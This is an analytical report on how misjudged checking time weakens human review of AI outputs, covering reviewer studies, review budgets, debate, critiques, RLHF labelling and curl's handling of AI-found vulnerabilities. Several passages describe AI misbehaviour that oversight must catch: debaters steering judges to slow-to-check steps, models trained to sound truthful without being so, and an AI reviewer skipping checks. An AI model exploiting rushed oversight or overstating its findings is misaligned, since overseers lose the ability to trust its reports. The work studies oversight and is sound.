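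A reviewer often has little besides her time estimate to help her decide when to stop checking, because she can't see whether an error remains. In one group studied in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed an AI's responses for an average of 55 seconds. They spent about as long on responses that broke one of the task's constraints as on responses that followed them all.

### How quickly checking finds errors

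A simple model shows how misleading a clean check can be. Suppose an output contains a fault, and in every minute of checking the reviewer has the same chance of noticing it if she hasn't already. The chance that she has found it after *t* minutes is then

d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the average time it takes her to find a fault that is there. If τ is 30 minutes, a 15-minute check finds 39% of faults. A reviewer who believes that τ is 10 minutes expects the same check to find 78%.

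Suppose she spends 15 minutes on each of 100 outputs, 20 of which are faulty. She catches about eight of the faulty outputs and accepts the other 92 outputs, including 12 faulty ones. An output she accepts therefore has a 13% chance of being faulty, but she believes the chance is about 5%. To be 95% sure that an output has no faults, she would need to check it for 47 minutes, but she thinks 16 are enough. If she forecasts 16 minutes, her overrun ratio against needed time is about 3.

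She may not discover her mistake from her results either. She expected to find about 16 faults and found eight, so she could conclude that she is slower at finding faults than she thought. But she could also conclude that only 10% of the outputs were faulty. If she did, and still believed that τ is 10, she would think seven and a half minutes was enough to check each output. She would find 22% of the faults with checks that short.

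*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces this curve to search theory from the 1940s, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes it as a common choice for modelling how people detect AI errors. Its returns diminish, so with τ at 30 minutes, the first 15 minutes find 39% of faults and the next 15 find another 24%. An experiment on manual software testing fits this pattern. Testers under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per unit of time, according to *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research.

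### Where the curve fails

A reviewer may lack the skill to recognise a fault however long she looks, and the curve doesn't account for this. In the payment change that retried failed charges, someone who didn't know about the provider's reference numbers could have read the two lines all day without seeing the double charge. If 20% of outputs are faulty and a reviewer can recognise only 60% of faults, an output in which she finds nothing still has at least a 9% chance of being faulty, however long she checks. More time on the same kind of check can't make her 95% sure that the output is correct, so she needs training or a colleague's help.

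Faults differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose half of them take an average of five minutes to find and the other half take an average of two hours. A 15-minute check catches 95% of the first kind and 12% of the second. A reviewer who quickly finds several easy faults might conclude that she finds faults quickly in general, and stop when only the hard ones are left.

Further checking sometimes stops being useful. Once the billing engineer had confirmed that a script made all 1,400 lines of renaming changes, rereading them would have added almost nothing. The curve also omits false alarms, which a longer check might produce or clear up.

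### When checking seems too costly

A reviewer who overestimates the effort of a check may not start it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer if checking seems to take more effort than the benefit justifies.

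They tested this account in experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was wrong a fifth of the time. When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted its wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and a wrong route always went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in the largest ones it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

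An explanation helped people catch the AI's errors only if it was easy to check. When the AI gave its route through a maze as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with no explanation. When the AI's route was highlighted and turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct maze was raised from one cent to 50 cents.

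These experiments varied how much effort checking took, but Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict that effort. We can therefore only infer that someone who wrongly expects a long check will behave like someone who faces one. Some participants may also have accepted a wrong answer because they got lost while checking a large maze, rather than because they skipped the check.

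Spending longer on a decision doesn't always help people catch an AI's errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations. Higher stakes may make reviewers worry for longer without checking any better.

People's own accounts give the cost-benefit view some support. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said that how much they checked an AI's output depended on the consequences of an error, while 11% said they didn't check at all. The main reason seemed to be a lack of expertise, although only 3% of participants explained why they didn't check.

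Lijo's model can be used to calculate how wrong estimates of either kind affect the decision to stop. A reviewer who wants to minimize total working time should continue until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work. She should therefore stop after τ × ln(qL/τ) minutes, where *q* is the share of outputs that are faulty and *L* is the extra time a missed fault adds to later work. If qL is no greater than τ, she shouldn't check at all.

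The table applies this rule with 20% of outputs faulty. It uses figures from one of Lijo's examples, in which a missed fault wastes ten hours and a fault found in time takes ten minutes to fix. The true τ is 30 minutes in every row, and the total includes the time spent checking and fixing and the time lost to missed faults.

| What she believes τ is | Time she spends checking | Faults found | Average total per output |
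|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 56% | 79 minutes |
| 30 minutes (correct) | 41 minutes | 75% | 73 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 24 minutes | 56% | 79 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0 minutes | 0% | 120 minutes |

A reviewer who thinks faults are three times easier to find than they are stops checking at almost the same point as one who thinks they are three times harder. The first stops because she thinks she would probably have found any fault by then, and the second because she thinks another minute is unlikely to reveal one. The result is worst when a reviewer thinks the check would take so long that she skips it.

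An overestimate has the opposite effect if the reviewer must reach a fixed standard. A reviewer who had to be 95% sure and believed τ was 90 minutes would check for about two hours and 20 minutes when 47 minutes would be enough. She would waste an hour and a half but miss very few faults. Whether an overestimate leads her to skip the check or spend too long on it therefore depends partly on whether anyone holds her to a standard.

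Huang and colleagues use a similar model to show that a small difference in checking skill can lead a worker to accept AI output without checking it, even if the worker is neither biased nor lazy. A tight time limit can have the same effect on people who check poorly, because they no longer have time to do the work themselves and expect to gain little from checking.

Lijo tested a related prediction, that a reviewer who trusts the AI too much will check less and miss more errors, but used an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a planted error, and could look up each of the nine figures in a brief. When told the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12 errors. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs and missed nine errors. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the misses came from checking too little.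 People may not respond to a stated error rate in the same way.

### Whether faster checking is better checking

If checking seems to take too much effort, an obvious remedy is to make it easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

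In the first study, participants used the existing display and found the trace long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's trace. Before each check, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand, but not how long the check would take. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 77% of outputs correctly and took 525 seconds on average. They judged 57% correctly with a flowchart and 63% with a short text with citations, taking about 390 seconds with each. Participants were slowest and most accurate with the list, but each display came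 with different tasks, and the times include thinking aloud. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four outputs with the original display and four with the new one. Half the outputs were wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes. This table's counts of errors caught and correct outputs rejected are calculated from the published averages.

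| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new display, and did so somewhat faster, but they became more confident in the wrong outputs they accepted. With so few participants, the time savings could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely statistically significant. If the rise is real, it could shorten later checks, because someone who feels sure after four minutes has little reason to allow ten next time.

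A larger experiment found that two ways of speeding up a check had very different effects on missed errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to each judge 15 AI-generated answers about science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

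| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgements only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Felt effort (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

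The rates of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected are calculated from the published accuracy and overall acceptance figures. Accuracy alone is misleading here. It differed by only five percentage points between the groups, a gap small enough to be due to chance, but people who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who had the full article. They also rejected fewer correct answers, which made up for about half of the accuracy they lost by accepting more wrong ones.

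In this group, retrieved passages cut checking time by 28% without causing more missed errors, but they led people to reject more correct answers. On answers that listed or summarised several points, people with passages did slightly worse than those with the full article, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The passages may leave out the paragraph needed to check an answer, in which case rereading them won't help.

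Participants could hardly tell from their own experience which shortcut was risky, because passages and explanations felt about equally easy and people's confidence in their judgements was nearly the same in all three groups. However, the explanations may have been unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, while participants read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct.

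### Changing the time available

These tools changed both what people saw and how long they took, so experiments that change only the time are a more direct test of whether short checks cause missed errors. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding took 48 seconds without a timer and 39 with one. They followed 51% of the AI's wrong recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a clearer effect in a pathology task with 28 participants. Their reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, but this measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad, so it doesn't show how many more errors they missed.

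Adding time can also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people decided more accurately if they had to wait ten seconds before their final decision whenever they reported high trust in the AI. That is when they were most likely to accept an answer without much thought.

The largest effect comes from a small radiology trial that did not involve AI. Five radiologists read 60 abdominal scans at their normal pace and 60 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in six scans at the normal pace and 16 at the faster one.

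Routine hospital records show a much weaker link between speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which radiologists averaged 25.8 minutes per scan on 27 CT scans with reporting discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on comparison scans. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps, but 16% more time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate.

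The records may be consistent with the trial, because radiologists in ordinary practice decide how long to spend on each scan and presumably slow down for difficult ones. A scan with a missed error may have received more time than average and still needed more. There could likewise be no link between time spent and missed errors in code reviewers' logs, even if halving the time for every check would make reviewers miss many more errors.

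## How wrong estimates distort review budgets in scalable oversight

A reviewer who underestimates a single check can keep working on it, but a team with a fixed review budget has to take the extra time from other outputs. Suppose a team has 40 reviewer hours for 100 outputs from an AI agent. Eighty take 15 minutes each to check and 20 take two hours each, but nobody knows beforehand which are which.

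If the team lead plans from the typical output, she will allow 15 minutes for each and expect to finish in 25 hours. Her estimate is right for 80 of the outputs, but the 20 hard ones take 40 hours on their own, so the batch needs 60 hours, 2.4 times what she expected.

How many checks the team completes depends on how it spends its 40 hours.

| How the team works | Complete checks | Hours used |
|---|---|---|
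| In order of arrival, with no time limit | about 67 | 40 |
| Stop every check after 24 minutes | 80 | 28 |
| Stop after 24 minutes, then return to unfinished checks | 87 | 39 |
| Know every needed time and do the quickest first | 90 | 40 |

Dividing 40 hours equally among 100 outputs sets a limit of 24 minutes for each. Reviewers finish each easy check nine minutes early and abandon each hard one with 96 minutes of work left. This leaves 12 hours unused, but the unused time won't appear in the time log if reviewers spend the full 24 minutes on easy outputs too.

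Reviewers can return to the unfinished checks without forecasting anything. If they can resume where they stopped, the team completes 87 checks, nearly as many as it would with perfect knowledge. In this batch, the rigid limit does more harm than not knowing which outputs are hard.

However, counting complete checks favours easy outputs. If most of the serious faults are in the 20 hard outputs, the team might do better to spend all 40 hours on those and leave the other 80 unchecked. To do that, it would need to be able to sort the batch by predicted effort.

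### When outputs keep arriving

Many teams receive outputs continuously. Suppose an agent submits two an hour, with the same mix of easy and hard checks, and the team lead allows 24 minutes for each. She expects one reviewer to be busy for 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the time. But the true average is 36 minutes, so each hour brings 72 minutes of work, which is 120% of what the reviewer can do. After a 40-hour week, the backlog is about 13 outputs, or eight hours of work, and it will keep growing unless something changes.

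If the reviewer limits every check to 24 minutes, her average falls to 16.8 minutes and she is busy only 56% of the time. The backlog clears, so a manager who watches only the queue would think the problem had gone away, but the reviewer no longer finishes any of the hard checks.

Even a correct average can give a misleading forecast of waiting time. Suppose the team lead learns that checks average 36 minutes and slows the agent to one output every 45 minutes, which keeps the reviewer 80% busy. If outputs arrive at random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

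average wait = λ × (average of the squared check times) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

λ is the number of arrivals per minute, and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If every check took exactly 36 minutes, outputs would wait 72 minutes on average. With the assumed mix of short and long checks, they wait 170 minutes on average, because everything that arrives during a two-hour check waits for it to finish. These figures are calculated from invented inputs, and real reviewers can reorder their queues.

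The number of outputs that need a human check is also hard to predict. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, which ask questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, they looked for the policy that sent the fewest cases to a human while still reaching a chosen level of reliability, then tested that policy on new cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

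Someone who judged the two systems by their accuracy would have budgeted the same number of reviews for both, though one needed a third more. The study measured the share of cases reviewed but not how long each review took, and errors in estimating the number of reviews and the time per review multiply. A planner who expects 296 reviews of 15 minutes for every 1,000 cases will budget 74 hours. If the system needs 392 reviews and they average 36 minutes, the total is 235 hours, more than three times as much.

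### Dividing checks between types of task

A team that can't check everything may check a sample of each type of task to estimate how often the AI gets that type wrong. It then has to decide how large each sample should be. Statisticians use the cost-adjusted Neyman rule, which is derived by comparing how much a minute of checking improves the estimate for each type.

Let *W* be the importance of a task type, *σ* the uncertainty (how much results vary from one output to the next, measured as a standard deviation), *c* the minutes per check and *n* the number of checks. The type then adds W²σ²/n to the expected squared error of the team's overall estimate. One more check reduces this by about W²σ²/n², so each minute of checking reduces it by about W²σ²/(cn²). If a minute achieves more for one type than for another, the team should move time towards the first type. It can't improve the split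 any further once a minute achieves the same for every type, and solving for *n* at that point gives

n ∝ Wσ/√c

The number of checks should be proportional to importance times uncertainty, divided by the square root of the effort per check. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in estimating that effort changes the relative number of checks only twofold.

For example, suppose two types of task are equally important and equally uncertain. The team lead believes that checking either takes 15 minutes, so she plans 80 checks of each in 40 hours, but a check of the second type actually takes an hour. With 40 hours, the best plan is about 53 checks of the first type and 27 of the second. If she instead does 32 of each to stay within 40 hours, the squared error is only 11% higher than under the best plan. Doing 80 of each would take 100 hours. Her wrong estimate therefore makes her greatly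 underestimate the total time, though splitting the checks equally adds little error.

To use the rule, the team must also know the uncertainty for each type, which it usually learns only by checking. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) developed a method that learns the uncertainty while spending the budget, described in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*. They tested it on surveys, where an AI model cheaply predicts people's answers and researchers use a smaller number of real answers to correct the predictions. For each question, the relevant uncertainty is how much real answers still vary after allowing for the AI's prediction.

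The method starts with three human answers per question, then repeatedly picks the question where another answer should reduce the error most per unit of cost. It gives a bonus to questions whose uncertainty is still poorly known. In a simulation with 100 questions, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human answers.

The savings were much smaller on data from a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents. The method needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer answers once the budget reached about 2,000, but an equal split was more accurate below about 1,650. The trouble came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happened to agree, the method underestimated how much answers varied and collected too few additional answers. A team that finds no faults in its first few checks of a task type could make the same mistake.

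The method doesn't estimate how long checks take. Ye and colleagues gave it the correct costs in invented scenarios where costs were unequal, and its error was 1.8% to 8.0% lower than with an equal split. They didn't test it with wrong costs. Moderate errors would probably change the split only slightly, because it depends on the square root of cost, but this is an inference. The study also involved collecting survey answers, which is a different task from checking AI outputs.

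### Debate

The budget for a scalable oversight method depends on how much human work each check still requires. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge reads the arguments, sometimes asks questions and decides which answer is right.

In theory, the judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step it says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, identifying one takes 20 bits (zeros or ones). The judge then reads three more bits, the step's result and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. A computation a thousand times longer would add only ten bits.

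Those figures can't be converted into minutes. Each step in the analysis is a simple logical operation, but a judge in a real debate might have to decide whether billing software handles a lost reply correctly, which could take an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters of unlimited ability. They leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient and how judgements about human values would affect the effort required. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a related result for debates in which the judge must consult an outside source of answers, such as human opinion. The maximum number of consultations doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but each one could still be slow.

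A forecast of checking time based on the average step would probably be too low, because the debaters choose which step the judge examines. A dishonest debater has a reason to start a dispute about a step that takes a long time to check.

Experiments with human judges often report the number of rounds of argument instead of the minutes spent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that sessions averaged about 11 minutes. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after three rounds of either debate or "consultancy", in which a single AI argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

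Judges were already right 63.2% of the time before the debates began. At 11 minutes each, the 448 debates took about 82 hours and produced about 31 more correct answers than the judges' first guesses, or one for every two hours and 40 minutes of judging. A manager who looked only at the 11 minutes would greatly underestimate the judging time needed for each additional correct answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read and decided for themselves when to stop. They relied on people who could quote from the stories, either two debaters or one consultant. Debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies after 4.0, although one might expect two debaters to take up more of a judge's time than one consultant. Debates were about a third shorter overall, and judges were right more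 often (84% against 74%).

Judges who got a debate wrong had often stopped early. In 25% of the debates they misjudged, they decided after a single round, before either side could rebut the other, and in another 8% they stopped immediately after switching sides. Together, these percentages represent only about eight of roughly 25 misjudged debates. Stopping early may not have caused the mistakes, since judges may have stopped just as early in many debates they got right.

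The judges had little reason to hurry. The researchers paid them by the hour and subtracted only a small penalty from their score for each extra round. Under this rule, a judge who gave the right answer an 80% chance would get a higher net score from another round if it raised that probability to 83%. Judges who stopped after one round may therefore have expected to learn almost nothing from the next, though some may have been tired of the debate.

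*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used three fixed rounds of debate, partly to prevent early stopping. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and inattention contributed to a quarter of those errors, so a longer transcript didn't ensure careful reading. Judges who could question the AI debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript, so setting aside time for questions wouldn't have helped on this task.

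Combining verdicts from several judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, but six judges take about six times as many hours as one. A review budget based on the higher accuracy but only one judge's time will include far too few hours.

Estimates of judging time may also go out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. If judges need more time to keep up with stronger systems, budgets based on older experiments will be too small. A judge who runs out of time may not read the reply that exposes a false claim, in which case debate is little better than hearing one side.

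### AI-written critiques

A critique lists possible faults in an AI's output. The reviewer has to confirm or dismiss each one and then check whether the critique missed any. If a critic raises five points per output and each takes three minutes to settle, 100 outputs take 25 hours to review before anyone looks for further faults.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured how long people take at different levels of critique. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions themselves, judged pairs of AI answers, or judged pairs of AI critiques of those answers. The results below are for Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker model than today's best.

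| | Answer unaided | Judge two AI answers | Judge two AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: time | 23.2 minutes | 25.4 minutes | 21.3 minutes |
| Maths: correct | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| English reading: time | 22.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| English reading: correct | 34% | 67% | 64% |

Judging AI answers was 26% quicker than answering the English questions but 9% slower than answering the maths questions. A planner who assumed that checking is always quicker than doing the work would have been wrong about maths, though the extra two minutes came with a large gain in accuracy. Critiques saved about four minutes on maths and one minute on English, with little change in accuracy.

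Wen and colleagues set a limit of 20 minutes per question but let people spread their time over a package of questions. All three average times for maths questions exceeded the limit. Although the limit was an allowance rather than a forecast, a team that budgeted 20 minutes per question would have needed 27% more hours than planned to judge the AI's maths answers.

Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which people wrote the answers and critiques. On Chinese reading questions, judging two critiques took 10 minutes, compared with 18 for answering a question. Writing the two answers and two critiques brought the total to about 74 minutes. The 10-minute figure is right for a review budget only if AI writes the answers and critiques.

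A reviewer with too little time to test a critique may accept its conclusions or assume it lists every fault. Irons and colleagues found a similar problem with AI explanations. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time available, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls when people judge critiques in a hurry.

### Task decomposition

Another approach is to divide a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Someone has to choose the pieces, check each one and check that they fit together. Timed experiments on this approach are hard to find, so estimates of how much human time it takes are mostly calculated rather than measured.

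Suppose an AI splits a task in two and keeps halving the parts until there are 64 pieces. A reviewer then has to check the 64 pieces and the 63 steps that combine them. At five minutes each, the 127 checks take more than ten and a half hours. A planner who counts only the pieces will forecast about half of that. Random errors in the five-minute estimate would largely cancel out over so many checks, but consistently allowing three minutes instead of five would leave the budget more than four hours short.

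The joins between parts are easy to forget and can hide serious faults, such as the double charge in the billing software, where the retries and the reference numbers each worked as intended. Hurrying also does more damage when a verdict depends on many small checks. If each of the 127 checks has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 28%.

Wen and colleagues point out that decomposition requires solving every piece, while recursive critique follows one line of disagreement downwards. In the 64-piece example, following one line would take six choices and one final check, or 35 minutes. This saves time only if the critics lead the reviewer to the faulty piece.

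### How hurried labels can affect training

Human verdicts can also serve as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. Michael and colleagues warn that if raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this process trains models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

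Time limits could make the problem worse for difficult work. Suppose the team labels its batch of 100 outputs for training and marks an output "good" if nobody has found a fault within 24 minutes. Sixteen easy outputs and ten hard ones are faulty. For simplicity, assume that reviewers find a fault only if they complete the check, although the detection curve implies they would sometimes find one sooner. They then catch all 16 faulty easy outputs and miss all ten faulty hard ones.

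Ninety per cent of the labels are correct, but every hard output is labelled "good", so the training rewards faulty hard outputs as much as sound ones. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't help, because faulty hard outputs would still be labelled "good".

Experiments support part of this account. Radiologists who read scans at twice their normal speed made more major misses, and judges in the debate experiments sometimes accepted false answers. The claim that hurried labels then produce a worse model is an inference. Researchers could test it by having people label the same outputs with and without time pressure, training a model on each set of labels and comparing the results, but no such experiment seems to have been published. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) recommends measuring how much an oversight method amplifies existing mistakes before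 using it for training.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how the damage could build up in a system that generates candidate results, keeps those that pass a check and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid results become rarer. If the check still accepts the same share of invalid results, the accepted invalid results can eventually outnumber the new valid ones. The invented figures below are for 1,000 candidates, 500 of them invalid and the rest either new valid results or repeats. The check accepts 90% of valid results.

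| Stage | New valid results generated | New valid results accepted | Invalid results accepted, careful check (5%) | Invalid results accepted, hurried check (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 300 | 270 | 25 | 50 |
| Middle | 50 | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| Late | 20 | 18 | 25 | 50 |

In the middle stage, the system still gains more valid results than invalid ones if reviewers check carefully, but not if they rush. A team that based its budget on the early stage could therefore allow too little time later, even if its reviewers worked as planned.

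Retraining can also make the system more likely to repeat an error that a reviewer missed. In one version of the model, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of generating an accepted result, rather than a similar one that the system hasn't kept, by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.65, the odds grow almost 150-fold in ten rounds, whether or not the result is valid. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling the system back towards a fixed starting point in every round limits this growth. If the pull is as strong as the reinforcement, the odds never exceed 2.7 times their original level.

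## How wrong estimates distort red-teaming

A red team can finish its search on schedule and still have most of the work ahead, because someone has to check what it found. The best-documented checks are of flaws that AI models find in software. A flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to do harm. Otherwise, it is an ordinary bug.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. One is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about curl's security reports throughout the year.

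### From report to fix

In *The pressure* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that when a report arrives, someone has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team.

Verifying a claim can be quick. When a program misuses its memory, a standard testing tool can detect the error as it happens. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model found and Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were real.

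But the tool can't distinguish mistakes from surprising behaviour that is intended. In May, a Mythos Preview scan of curl's 178,000 lines reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent "a number of hours" on the list and accepted only one, which was low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

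The reviewer also has to rule out duplicates. Stenberg says in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl now receives very detailed duplicates, which probably take longer to recognise than short ones. Duplicates may be rarer elsewhere. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found only two entries marked as duplicates among 2,736 in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, though Anthropic had withdrawn another 245, some of which may also have been duplicates.

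Judging severity took more effort than early figures suggested. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. The later test was more lenient in one way, since a critical flaw that reviewers downgraded to high still counted toward the 62.4%. The April reports may have been easier to rate because the early searches concentrated on memory errors. Anyone who planned from the April figures would have expected to correct far fewer ratings.

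People disagree about severity too. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* rates one flaw low and describes it as affecting only programs that use an extremely rare option, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in a Spanish database, rates the same flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg reported that one Friday in April he confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug.

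Confirming a flaw may take much less time than getting a fix to users. On 15 September, curl received a report of one of its worst flaws in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours but did not release the fix until 14 October, even after cutting two weeks from its release schedule. The fix needs checking too. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a batch of fixes, researchers use AI to look for omissions in them and for similar mistakes in nearby code.

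### How long curl's checks take

Stenberg once estimated that three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. These figures are estimates, not timings, from a period when people were sending curl many worthless reports, often written by AI.

Those reports became so common that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. From March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. About 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and more of the rest described real bugs. Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

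Better reports don't necessarily take less time to handle. They often include code that triggers the flaw, which saves the reviewer from writing it, but they also run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. And a reviewer can close a false report as soon as she dismisses it, but a real vulnerability still needs a fix and an advisory.

Some checks have been fairly quick. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* says that curl received 18 reports within 24 hours on a Thursday, a public holiday, and had assessed most of them by Monday morning. At 1.5 to 12 hours each, 18 reports would take 27 to 216 hours. The security team presumably spent closer to 27 hours, because it was small and most of its members didn't work on curl full time. That time excludes most of the work on fixes, which had only started.

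The number of findings was harder to forecast. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November, the team had confirmed 81, even though it had refused new reports throughout July and become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability. A plan based on the April forecast would have fallen well short even if it had allowed the right amount of time for each vulnerability. Curl is unusual, however, because the rewards it used to offer attracted more reports and more noise than those of comparable open-source projects.

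### Findings that nobody has checked

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows what happened to the flaws that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
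| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

At least 28,000 findings, or about three-quarters, had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human review is what limits how many it can disclose. The firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, so they reviewed about 27 a day between then and November. At that pace they would need nearly three years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing more.

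The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The number of patches is also a flawed measure. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on schneier.com, called it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched by May. Anthropic's explanation was that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had barely begun, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

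Anthropic doesn't report how many hours each stage took, so another red team can't use its counts to estimate how much time to set aside for checking. But the counts suggest that a team with a capable model should expect to spend most of its human effort on checking.

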